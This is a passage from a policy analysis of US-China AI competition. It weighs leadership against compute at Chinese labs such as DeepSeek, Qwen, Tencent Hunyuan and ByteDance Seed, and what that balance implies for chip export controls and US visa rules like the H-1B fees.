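Senior people have left under Wu, too. 凤凰网's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，知情人士称下一步或创业* (2026) reports the departure of Huang Wenhao, who ran model evaluation, and says several other leading researchers left over the previous year, some to found companies. 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组* (2026) argues that Seed now works like a production line, which can keep running whoever leaves. This seems more plausible for routine training than for decisions like the one on Seedance, and it was Wu who organised the production line.

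### Tencent's Hunyuan group

Yao joined Tencent as chief AI scientist, in charge of both its language models and its AI infrastructure, and reports to the company's president. According to *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (郑, 2026), his main changes were to discard a large amount of training data that did little for the model, stop Hunyuan from pursuing leaderboard rankings, and have researchers design the model and Tencent's chatbot together.

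Cutting bad data is one way good leadership can make up for scarce compute. Training a model on 30% less text takes about 30% less compute, and the model performs just as well if the discarded text was useless. More staff could have helped sort the data, but someone first had to decide that some of it wasn't worth keeping.

Hy3 preview and Hy3 allow a partial comparison because both have 295 billion parameters and use 21 billion at a time. Tencent says Hy3 makes half as many common-sense errors as Hy3 preview and less than half as many false statements in tests based on real usage. But it attributes the improvement to both more compute in post-training and better, more varied data. So compute changed along with the methods, even though model size did not.

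The tests were Tencent's own. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the Hunyuan team has not published scores on some common benchmarks, which it considers too easy for current models. Ignoring leaderboards may have improved the model, but it also makes Yao's effect harder to measure. Tencent says daily use of Hy3 preview grew twentyfold after its release, but this is weak evidence of quality because Tencent can put the model into its own products.

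Yao has not yet brought Tencent to the front of the field. Deng (2026) reports in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* that in June he was still answering questions about whether the company had fallen behind. Hy4 has about 700 billion parameters, fewer than some Chinese rivals, and the team admits that it overthinks and needs better post-training. Asked how it would catch up with limited chips, the team said it was getting the most out of what it had.

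A year is too short to judge a research direction. *姚顺雨重整腾讯多模态路线* (苗, 2026) reports that Yao has shifted Tencent's work on images and video from generating content to understanding a situation and acting in it. Tencent merged its language and multimodal model departments in July, and the first results may come with the next generation of models.

### Qwen without Lin Junyang

Alibaba, by contrast, lost its best-known research leader. Lin Junyang left in early March 2026, when some people at Alibaba doubted his strategy of releasing models openly, according to 凤凰网's *千问前负责人另起炉灶，腾讯、高榕押注下一代智能体* (2026). Qwen then had no permanent head for about half a year, though Zhou Jingren of Alibaba Cloud stood in at first. 正见TrueView's *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026) counts three reorganisations between March and June, after which the model team answered to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. In September Alibaba made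 Liu Dayiheng, a senior Qwen researcher, the permanent head.

Qwen remained competitive after this upheaval, which suggests that its results did not depend heavily on one person. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, its largest and most capable model, within about five months of Lin's departure. By September it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work, but only seventh in the world on the same firm's general intelligence index, according to 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). Qwen might have ranked higher if Lin had stayed.

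Several things could have hidden the effect of losing Lin. *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026) reports that Liu already ran pretraining when Lin left, and temporarily took over post-training and coding. Some of the work on Qwen 3.8 Max may also have begun under Lin. Anthropic alleges that distillation took place at Alibaba from May to July, when the team was presumably finishing the model, and a laboratory that can copy a stronger model's answers has less need of a leader's guidance.

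Qwen 3.8 Max has reportedly also taken over some research decisions. Liu said in September that it had built training data, designed experiments and found faults for more than a month with almost no human help. Alibaba says 33 rounds of this work raised the model's Artificial Analysis score from 40 to 45. If models can already choose useful experiments within a known approach, a shortage of research leaders should matter less for routine improvement, and compute should matter more.

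Reports about personnel need some caution. In November Alibaba denied a rumour that Qwen's head of post-training, Zhou Hao, had left, and said it would sue the online publisher behind it, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). Alibaba evidently thinks that losing another leader, or appearing to, would harm the company.

### DeepSeek's founder and its departures

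DeepSeek is the best evidence that a Chinese laboratory doesn't need a leader trained in America. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, came from finance. According to labindex.pages.dev, DeepSeek's research group has only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and he attends every team's meetings, much like an academic adviser to more than 100 researchers. Liu Dayiheng, who has a doctorate from Sichuan University, is another example of a leader who wasn't trained in America. Still, DeepSeek's success seems to support the broader idea that leaders matter, because the laboratory has outdone richer rivals with few chips and an unusual founder.

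Several DeepSeek researchers left around the time the company was developing V4. 投资界's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026) lists Wang Bingxuan; Luo Fuli, who joined Xiaomi in November 2025; and Ruan Chong, who joined a self-driving company in January 2026. Guo Daya, a core contributor to the reasoning model R1, left in March and joined ByteDance in April, the same month DeepSeek released V4. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, V4-Pro was closer to the frontier than open-weight models had been through most of 2025.

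The departures therefore did no obvious harm. However, DeepSeek had already given outside developers a small version of V4 around January, so Guo had presumably done most of his work on the model before he left. DeepSeek's next major model will be a better test of whether the departures hurt the company, though they may be too few to matter because, according to 投资界, turnover among core researchers is fairly low and has slowed further since the first funding round.

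DeepSeek is trying to keep its staff. Liang reportedly told investors that failing to keep the team stable was the greatest risk on the way to human-level AI, and senior staff now hold share options. With the company worth more than 500 billion yuan, options on 0.01% of it could be worth about 50 million yuan ($7 million). Under Santos and Hani's test, this expense suggests that a company regards its best people as scarce.

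Guo left DeepSeek because he wanted to work on agents, which had low priority there, and ByteDance offered him ample resources, according to 超聚焦's *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员* (2026). DeepSeek then set up a product department in October and put more effort into agents. Giving agents low priority could be called a leadership mistake, of the kind a laboratory with a single decision-maker is prone to make. A shortage of compute may also have led DeepSeek to lose one of the people it most needed, since a laboratory with few chips has to neglect something.

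### Where new methods began

Chinese laboratories have produced original methods that others use. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses the compressed attention from DeepSeek's V2. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation, in which a model writes several answers to the same problem and learns from how each compares with the group's average. This method saves memory and compute because it doesn't need a second model to judge the answers, as older methods usually did. It became a standard way to train reasoning models. DeepSeek has since published sparse attention, which lets a model skip much of a long text, and Engram, a form of long-term memory stored outside the model.

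Moonshot built on earlier research to train Kimi K2, but it had to do more than copy. The model has a trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it using Muon, a training algorithm that researchers in America had tried on much smaller models. Muon made training unstable at that scale, so Moonshot invented a fix called QK-Clip.

New paradigms have mostly come from American companies. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. OpenAI showed what large language models could do and then, in September 2024, released o1, which showed that they could learn to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, which fits Yao's view that Chinese teams follow quickly once someone has shown that something is possible.

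Yao's career suggests that nationality has little to do with the ability to open a new line of research. After studying at Tsinghua, he proposed ReAct while working on his doctorate at Princeton, in the United States. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, such as looking something up, and many AI agents now work this way.

The record is too short to prove that China lacks such people. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance's Seed group all date only from 2023, and since then there have been perhaps two new paradigms, reasoning models and agents that learn through trial and error. If Chinese and American leaders were equally good, and each country's chance of finding a new paradigm were proportional to its compute, both paradigms could still easily have come from America. The chance of that would be 83% if America had ten times as much compute as China, and 91% if it had twenty times as much.

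Differences in what companies publish also skew the comparison. DeepSeek describes its methods in detail, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret, so American laboratories may have invented some of the same efficiency methods earlier. A new paradigm is much harder to hide because it becomes visible once a product uses it.

### Does bold research need spare compute?

People who blame chips have a good reply to the leadership argument, which is that a laboratory with less compute can try fewer unproven ideas. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and needs 60 to keep up with known methods. Each unproven project takes five units and has a one in ten chance of working. The laboratory can run eight such projects and has a 57% chance that at least one succeeds. If it loses 30 units, it can run only two, and the chance falls to 19%.

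So a 30% loss of compute removes three quarters of the bold projects, even though the same people are in charge. The loss may also make those people more cautious. A manager with eight bold projects can expect at least one to succeed, while a manager with two will probably see both fail and may sensibly choose safer work. To outsiders, this looks like a lack of courage. Lin described much the same situation at AGI-Next when he complained that delivery work used up most of his team's compute.

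ByteDance's refusal to take shortcuts shows how money can make a bold choice easier. Zhang Yiming reportedly told Seed in July that it would not rely on distillation (TechNode, *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation*, 2026). On 5 December Zhu Wenjia, who leads part of Seed's post-training, said that taking shortcuts now could make it hard to reach the upper limit of intelligence (王, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, 2026). The slower route takes more compute, which ByteDance can afford more easily than a start-up can.

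But within China, laboratories with more chips don't seem to be consistently more original. DeepSeek has far fewer chips than ByteDance, yet it has explored turning text into images before a model reads it and has consulted brain scientists about new ways for models to learn. ByteDance's best-known plans mostly extend proven methods. They include more pretraining, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026), and reportedly a model with five trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). This favours leadership as an explanation for differences between Chinese laboratories, but it is not conclusive. ByteDance may keep its boldest work secret, and DeepSeek can spare a larger share of its chips for research because it builds few products.

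Unproven ideas that need few chips to test offer a way to tell the two explanations apart. If a shortage of chips is the problem, Chinese laboratories should avoid unproven ideas that need many chips to test but pursue those that need few as readily as American laboratories do. If leadership is the problem, they should neglect both kinds. Yao says that people in China hesitate over continual learning, and Liang reportedly thinks research on it needs very few chips. Together these remarks suggest that leadership is the problem. But DeepSeek is itself working on continual learning, and an idea that needs few chips to try may still need a large training run before anyone is convinced that it works.

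A laboratory that gets many more chips and keeps the same leaders would provide better evidence. DeepSeek's stock of chips apparently at least doubled in the spring of 2026. If the share of its compute going to unproven projects rises, a lack of chips had been holding those projects back. If nearly all of the new chips go to larger versions of V4, the limit is more likely to be what Liang and his researchers want to try. DeepSeek could answer this from its own records, but outsiders will have to judge from what it publishes over the next year or two.

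Researchers who change laboratories provide a smaller test. Guo now has more chips at ByteDance than he could get for agents at DeepSeek. Lin founded Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai with money from Tencent, two venture capital firms and a state fund (Dina, 2026, *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*). Lin no longer has to serve Alibaba's customers, but almost certainly has fewer chips in total. If Qwen's much larger team adopts a method that Pragmatik produces, it will be hard to argue that Qwen had lacked only compute.

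## What each answer implies for US export controls and immigration

The US government can limit how many advanced chips Chinese laboratories buy or rent, and it can make it easier or harder for Chinese researchers to work in America. How much either policy would slow China's AI progress depends on whether computing power or talent is the main limit on that progress.

### How the effects depend on the binding constraint

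If computing power is the main limit, export controls on chips slow Chinese labs, and losing some researchers would hardly hurt them, because those who remain already have too few chips. If talent is the main limit, chip controls slow them less, and each leading researcher who settles in the United States helps an American lab and hurts a Chinese one.

In the earlier worked example, the Chinese laboratory has as many researchers as its American rival but a twentieth of the compute, and σ measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. The table uses this example to give rough figures for the change in each laboratory's research effort.

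| σ | China: half the compute lost | China: a tenth of researchers lost | America: the same number of researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | −8% | −9% | +5% |
| 0.89 | −34% | −4% | +5% |
| 0.5 | −49% | −0.5% | +5% |

The American gain is about 5% in every row, because the American laboratory has a balanced supply of chips and people. So attracting researchers helps the United States whichever side is right about China, and only the harm to China is in dispute. (The example assumes that the people who move are as good as the average researcher at both laboratories.)

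If a senior research leader makes everyone else 10% more productive, the laboratory loses about 9% of its output when that leader leaves, whatever the value of σ. A shortage of such leaders would therefore justify an immigration policy that focuses on a few people, even if chips were also scarce.

If chips and researchers are complements, building data centres in America makes each extra researcher there more useful, so the two policies reinforce each other. Their effects on China partly overlap, because losing researchers matters less to a laboratory that is already short of compute. At an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, a Chinese laboratory that has lost half its compute loses only about 0.3% of its research effort if a tenth of its researchers then leave.

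### The case for tight chip controls

The leading advocates of chip controls accept that China has AI talent. McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in every part of AI, including research talent, except computing power. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee for the Hudson Institute think tank, Feith (2026) described China's engineers as world-class but expected compute to be decisive. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies US competition with the Chinese Communist Party, says China has some of the world's best AI engineers.

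If they are right, even sales of older chips could matter a lot. McGuire considered a sale of three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026. These would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If four large companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest operating at the end of 2025. The sale would also roughly double China's total compute, as estimated by Zakaria. By the earlier formulas, a doubling would cut three to five months from China's lag, which is measured at only three to seven months.

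The House committee adds that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. Advanced memory and packaging are scarce, so the parts in an H200 for Alibaba could have gone into a chip for an American data centre. While the shortage lasts, one country's gain in chips is the other's loss, as it is with researchers.

Feith thinks controls on chipmaking machines may matter even more than controls on chips, since the machines determine how many chips China can make in future. The House committee considers the controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines the best example of controls that worked. The United States and the Netherlands have kept those machines out of China since 2019, and China still can't make the most advanced chips at scale. China could still buy most older lithography machines, and its share of the Dutch company ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines rose from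 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

Feith and the committee both asked Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt matching controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling. They also supported bills on chip licences and remote access. The committee's SCALE Act would tie the limit on chip exports to what China can already produce at home. The November 2026 rule has since restricted much of the remote access they complained about.

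Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the most explicit case that compute is the main constraint. It grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but argues that talent, data and better algorithms are useless without enough compute. It also argues that better algorithms can't replace compute, because researchers need compute to discover them. This is a claim that σ is low. Anthropic thinks closing loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

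Chip controls alone are unlikely to produce a 24-month lead, the upper end of Anthropic's range. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. By the earlier formulas, that gap implies a lag of about nine months if Chinese compute keeps growing as fast as American compute, or 16 months if it stops growing. A 24-month lag would require a 36-fold gap even if Chinese compute stopped growing. Stopping distillation and using AI systems to speed up their own development could both add to the lead, but 24 months still looks optimistic.

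Critics often object that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so Beijing would have pursued chips anyway. That is a good answer to the claim that controls caused the whole effort. But the same examples also show that China can master a difficult industry once it decides to, which should make advocates of controls less confident that the American advantage will last.

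The time horizon matters too. If the period that decides the AI competition ends in 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 will hardly affect the outcome, and neither will a student who starts a doctorate today. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic in the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, first disputes the assumption that transformative AI will arrive within two years and decide the competition. It points out that Anthropic's chief executive had earlier given 2026–2027 as the date. One slipped forecast is weak evidence against short timelines, especially now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

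Harithas predicted for CSIS that export controls would matter most once a single model takes millions of chips to train. That forecast looks less certain now that Anthropic has trained leading models with fairly small final training runs. The controls may instead work mainly by limiting experiments, which would slow Chinese laboratories without preventing them from training a large model.

### Whether chips are a lasting chokepoint

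*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, disputes the idea that whoever controls chips controls AI. It argues that high demand makes smuggling profitable and that developers can increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs. It cites DeepSeek, whose success it attributes to careful memory management and synthetic data. It also argues that countries gain from spreading AI through their economies, which they can often do with smaller models and older chips.

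These arguments show that some chips get past the controls and that progress depends on more than compute, but they don't show that compute has stopped being the binding constraint. Even if smugglers supply many chips, Chinese laboratories can still be short of them, and the higher price of chips in China suggests that they are. American laboratories can also use DeepSeek's methods, and some of DeepSeek's synthetic data allegedly came from American models.

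The point about spreading AI through the economy is more persuasive, though it concerns a different goal. China could use AI widely even if its best models remained six months behind. But serving hundreds of millions of users also takes chips, so a shortage would slow both adoption and research, though perhaps adoption less severely.

Chatham House wants governments to use several layers of control instead of relying on chip controls. They would set compute thresholds for training, limit who can query powerful models and how much, and check who rents computing power. The first and third measures also restrict compute, so the proposal would extend chip controls more than replace them. It would also need other countries to cooperate, and Chatham House complains that Washington's frequent policy changes have made planning difficult for US allies.

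### The case for putting talent first

In their 2025 study of DeepSeek's authors, Zegart and Johnston argued that US innovation policy had focused on computing and export controls and neglected the harder task of competing for people. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a brief based on that study, called for more effort to attract and keep foreign researchers and for better science education at home.

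A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution distinguishes a retention problem, in which American institutions train researchers who then leave, from an independence problem, in which China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the update's conclusion that neither visa curbs nor export controls alone can close the talent gap any longer. The distinction is useful because a visa can help retain a student already in the United States but has no effect on a researcher in China who never wanted to leave.

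Zegart and Johnston's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (Hoover Institution, September 2026) describes people as harder to develop, stockpile or replace than the chips and data centres usually used to measure the competition. This is true of experienced research leaders. But the report's evidence that China has plenty of homegrown researchers is a reason to doubt that losing a few would slow it much. The data support an open immigration policy mainly because it would help America.

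Micah Musser and colleagues similarly advised policymakers, in CSET's original report on its 2022 survey, to expect less from restrictions on compute and to put more effort into developing, attracting and keeping talent. But hardly any of their respondents worked at frontier scale, so the advice may not apply to the few companies that determine how far China's models lag.

The Brookings commentary *Why China is winning in tech* argues that importing talent is only a short-term workaround. It recommends that American schools stop sorting children into different mathematics classes so early and that the country give academic success as much prestige as sport. These may be good ideas, but a ten-year-old who benefits from them in 2026 is unlikely to finish a doctorate before the 2040s. The commentary also relies on China's 12 million graduates a year, but a frontier laboratory needs only a few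 hundred exceptional people.

Advocates of chip controls, in turn, neglect talent. Neither Feith's recommendations nor Anthropic's three proposals include making it easier for researchers to immigrate. Yet Anthropic also wants to lengthen America's lead, and by its own argument a country with abundant compute should benefit a lot from additional talent. The omission would be reasonable if the only aim were to slow China, which has plenty of researchers.

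### US visa rules in late 2026

Most foreign researchers who join American companies need a work visa, often the H-1B for skilled workers. According to the Center for Immigration Studies' *More on Trump's $100,000 H-1B Proclamation*, Congress caps new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, but universities and some non-profit employers are exempt. Holders can stay for up to six years.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions, mainly those for workers recruited from abroad. According to Employment Law Worldview, a legal blog, the fee did not apply to someone already in the United States if the government approved their change of status. So a company would usually have had to pay the fee to hire a Chinese researcher from Beijing, but often not to hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford.

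AI researchers are not automatically exempt from the fee. The government can waive it for an individual worker if the worker's presence is in the national interest, no American is available for the job, and other conditions are met. But its guidance says such exceptions should be "extraordinarily rare", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A federal court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, and the challengers appealed, according to the law firm Fragomen. A court in Massachusetts ruled against it on 8 June 2026. Klasko (2026) reports that the judge suspended that ruling four days later, which put the fee back in force while the government asked the appeals court to halt the ruling. The appeals court refused on 24 July, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee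 ruling* (Raymond, 2026).

In September, Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee through 21 September 2027, but the government still could not collect it, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025, updated after the extension). *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the administration adopted further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners.

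A second fee could affect AI laboratories more. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would set a fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap, including those for people with advanced American degrees. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the fee would not apply to extensions, changes of employer or employers exempt from the cap. The firm also says the government is considering a $100,000 fee for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work in the United States after they graduate.

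| Measure | Who it mainly affects | Main exemptions | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Workers recruited from abroad | Approved changes of status and extensions inside the US | Extended to September 2027, blocked by a court |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | New hires under the cap, including US graduates | Extensions, changes of employer, cap-exempt employers | Proposed |
| $100,000 fee for post-study work | New foreign graduates | Not settled | Under consideration |

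The August proposal therefore threatens retention more than the original fee does. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, most of the leading Chinese researchers who were already in America have stayed. Many such researchers begin by moving from a university to a first job, and the new fees would make that move more expensive.

Frontier laboratories could still afford the proposed fee of $103,265, which is less than a fifth of the American price of one server with eight B300 chips. The strongest researchers may also qualify for the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which is exempt from these fees. Small companies and promising graduates without a reputation have fewer options. Since nobody can reliably tell which graduates will become research leaders, making it harder to hire unknown ones may do harm that takes years to appear.

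The administration's stated policy on talent has become more welcoming. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that an August strategy promised to attract and retain leading foreign talent in fields important to national security. The previous year's National Security Strategy had described global talent as undercutting American workers. The Department of Homeland Security, which was due to publish its fee proposal about a week after Graham's report, justified the fee as a way to recover the costs of running the immigration system. Neither the strategy nor the fee is specific to China, so the fee could easily undo some of what the strategy is supposed to achieve.

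Rules on Chinese students have been inconsistent too. In 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and the Biden administration kept the ban. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would aggressively revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

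The effect of these policies on AI research is hard to measure. The $100,000 fee was in force for only about ten months, and it exempted many of the people who matter most to laboratories. Brookings reports falling enrolment of Chinese and other international students, but attributes it to several causes, including visa problems, suspicion of Chinese scientists and better universities in China. A fall in applications would also be weak evidence of an effect on AI unless one knew which students had stayed away.

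The potential loss is large, since people on temporary visas earned 59% of American doctorates in computer science in 2021, according to Brookings. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, which summarises a New York Times article, says that US policy has made foreign researchers less certain about coming or staying. Young people can react to that uncertainty even if a court later overturns the rule that caused it.

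### Knowledge that goes home

The security case for restricting Chinese researchers is that some will take valuable knowledge back to China. The Hoover Institution points to DeepSeek authors with American affiliations, most of whom are now in China with methods and credentials they acquired in the United States. The concern is reasonable even if the count is too high because some authors were misidentified. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 came close to the best American models.

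Some people also steal trade secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. But an experienced employee can learn a laboratory's unpublished methods without copying any files, and courts cannot remove that knowledge.

But immigration restrictions also keep talent in China. Suppose America admits 100 Chinese researchers and, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 87 stay, ten return to China and three go elsewhere. If America had refused all of them and they had worked in China instead, China would have 100 researchers rather than ten. Admitting them would help China more than refusing them only if each returnee was worth more than ten researchers who had never left. Even then, by refusing them America would lose the 87 who would have stayed.

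If half of the researchers who left China returned, the country would gain even if each were worth only a little more than two who had stayed. The return rate for current students may well be higher than the 10% in that sample. If China mainly lacks research leaders, one founder like Yang could be worth far more than ten ordinary researchers.

Even so, refusing visas is an imprecise way to prevent such cases. A visa officer can't tell which doctoral applicant will found a rival company in ten years. Laboratories can protect their secrets more precisely by limiting access to model weights and training methods, watching for unusual downloads and screening staff in sensitive jobs. These measures won't stop someone from leaving with good research judgment, but visa restrictions often won't either, because many people with such judgment are already in the United States.

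The case for restriction is strongest for people with military ties and for jobs that involve a laboratory's most valuable secrets. It is much weaker for students doing research that universities publish openly. Specialists still disagree about which people and jobs to restrict, and Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* presents experts on both sides.

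### What Beijing guards

China restricts the movement of some AI specialists as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information or be detained there. In March 2025, other outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company's owner held their passports.

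The Chinese government also recruits experienced scientists through its Qiming Plan. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign graduates in science and technology come to China without a job offer.

Beijing has tried to keep AI specialists at home while turning away a large shipment of H200s, but that doesn't necessarily mean it regards talent as scarcer than chips. Countries often guard things they have in abundance. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips because its companies have them and China wants more, which doesn't mean that chips are America's binding constraint. Similarly, China could limit some researchers' travel because they know things that would help a rival, even if China had plenty of other researchers.

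Travel limits also burden researchers more than the government. Recruitment is better evidence of a talent shortage because the government has to spend money on it. But the known recruitment incentives are modest, and many governments without a serious shortage try to attract foreign scientists.

Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is ambiguous too. The House committee cites reports that it approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance early in 2026, then held back the shipment in Hong Kong. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association has said that China imports chips "to catch up better". On that view, foreign chips are valuable until China can replace them with its own, and the people who will use those Chinese chips are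 a lasting asset.

The travel limits may reflect concern about losing senior leaders more than researchers in general. A government worried about the total number of researchers would have little reason to concentrate on founders and staff at leading laboratories. But these people also know the most secrets, so the limits can't show whether Beijing fears losing their leadership or their information.

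### How the two policies affect each other

Anthropic expects an American lead to attract talent. In its optimistic scenario for 2028, the world's best scientists and engineers continue to go where companies are building the most advanced AI. Researchers have reason to prefer laboratories with more chips, so chip controls would help American laboratories recruit by making Chinese ones worse places to work.

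Recent trends offer little support for this theory. Between 2022 and 2025, American companies widened their lead in compute, yet Ma and Yang found a growing share of leading researchers working in China. Most researchers who publish at conferences don't need a frontier cluster, so compute may attract those who do more strongly than these figures suggest. Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek to ByteDance suggests that resources can influence such people, but also shows that a researcher can find more chips without leaving China.

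Suspicion in America could push Chinese researchers to return to China. Those who expect trouble with visas, background checks or collaborations with former colleagues have more reason to accept an offer there. But pay, family, better Chinese universities and the success of companies such as DeepSeek also draw people home. Suspicion may therefore have contributed to the rise in returns, but we can't tell from the rise alone how much.

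There is less reason to think chip controls themselves drive researchers back to China. The controls make frontier work harder there, which should discourage researchers who need a lot of compute from returning. Some people may return out of patriotism or to help build a domestic chip industry, though these motives would probably affect hardware engineers more than people who train models.

Export controls and immigration policy can also conflict inside American companies. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A chip company may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer can work on some of its designs. As controls cover more technology, employers have more reason to hire someone else, even when the government wants that engineer to stay in the country.

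The November rule could make the conflict more visible in 2027. If Moonshot loses its data centres abroad, some of its researchers may want to work where they can still train large models. An American laboratory would benefit from hiring them whether talent or computing power limits China. Hiring each one on an H-1B visa would cost it $103,265 if the proposed fee takes effect, and perhaps another $100,000 if the government wins its appeal. Beijing might also try to stop the researchers from leaving.
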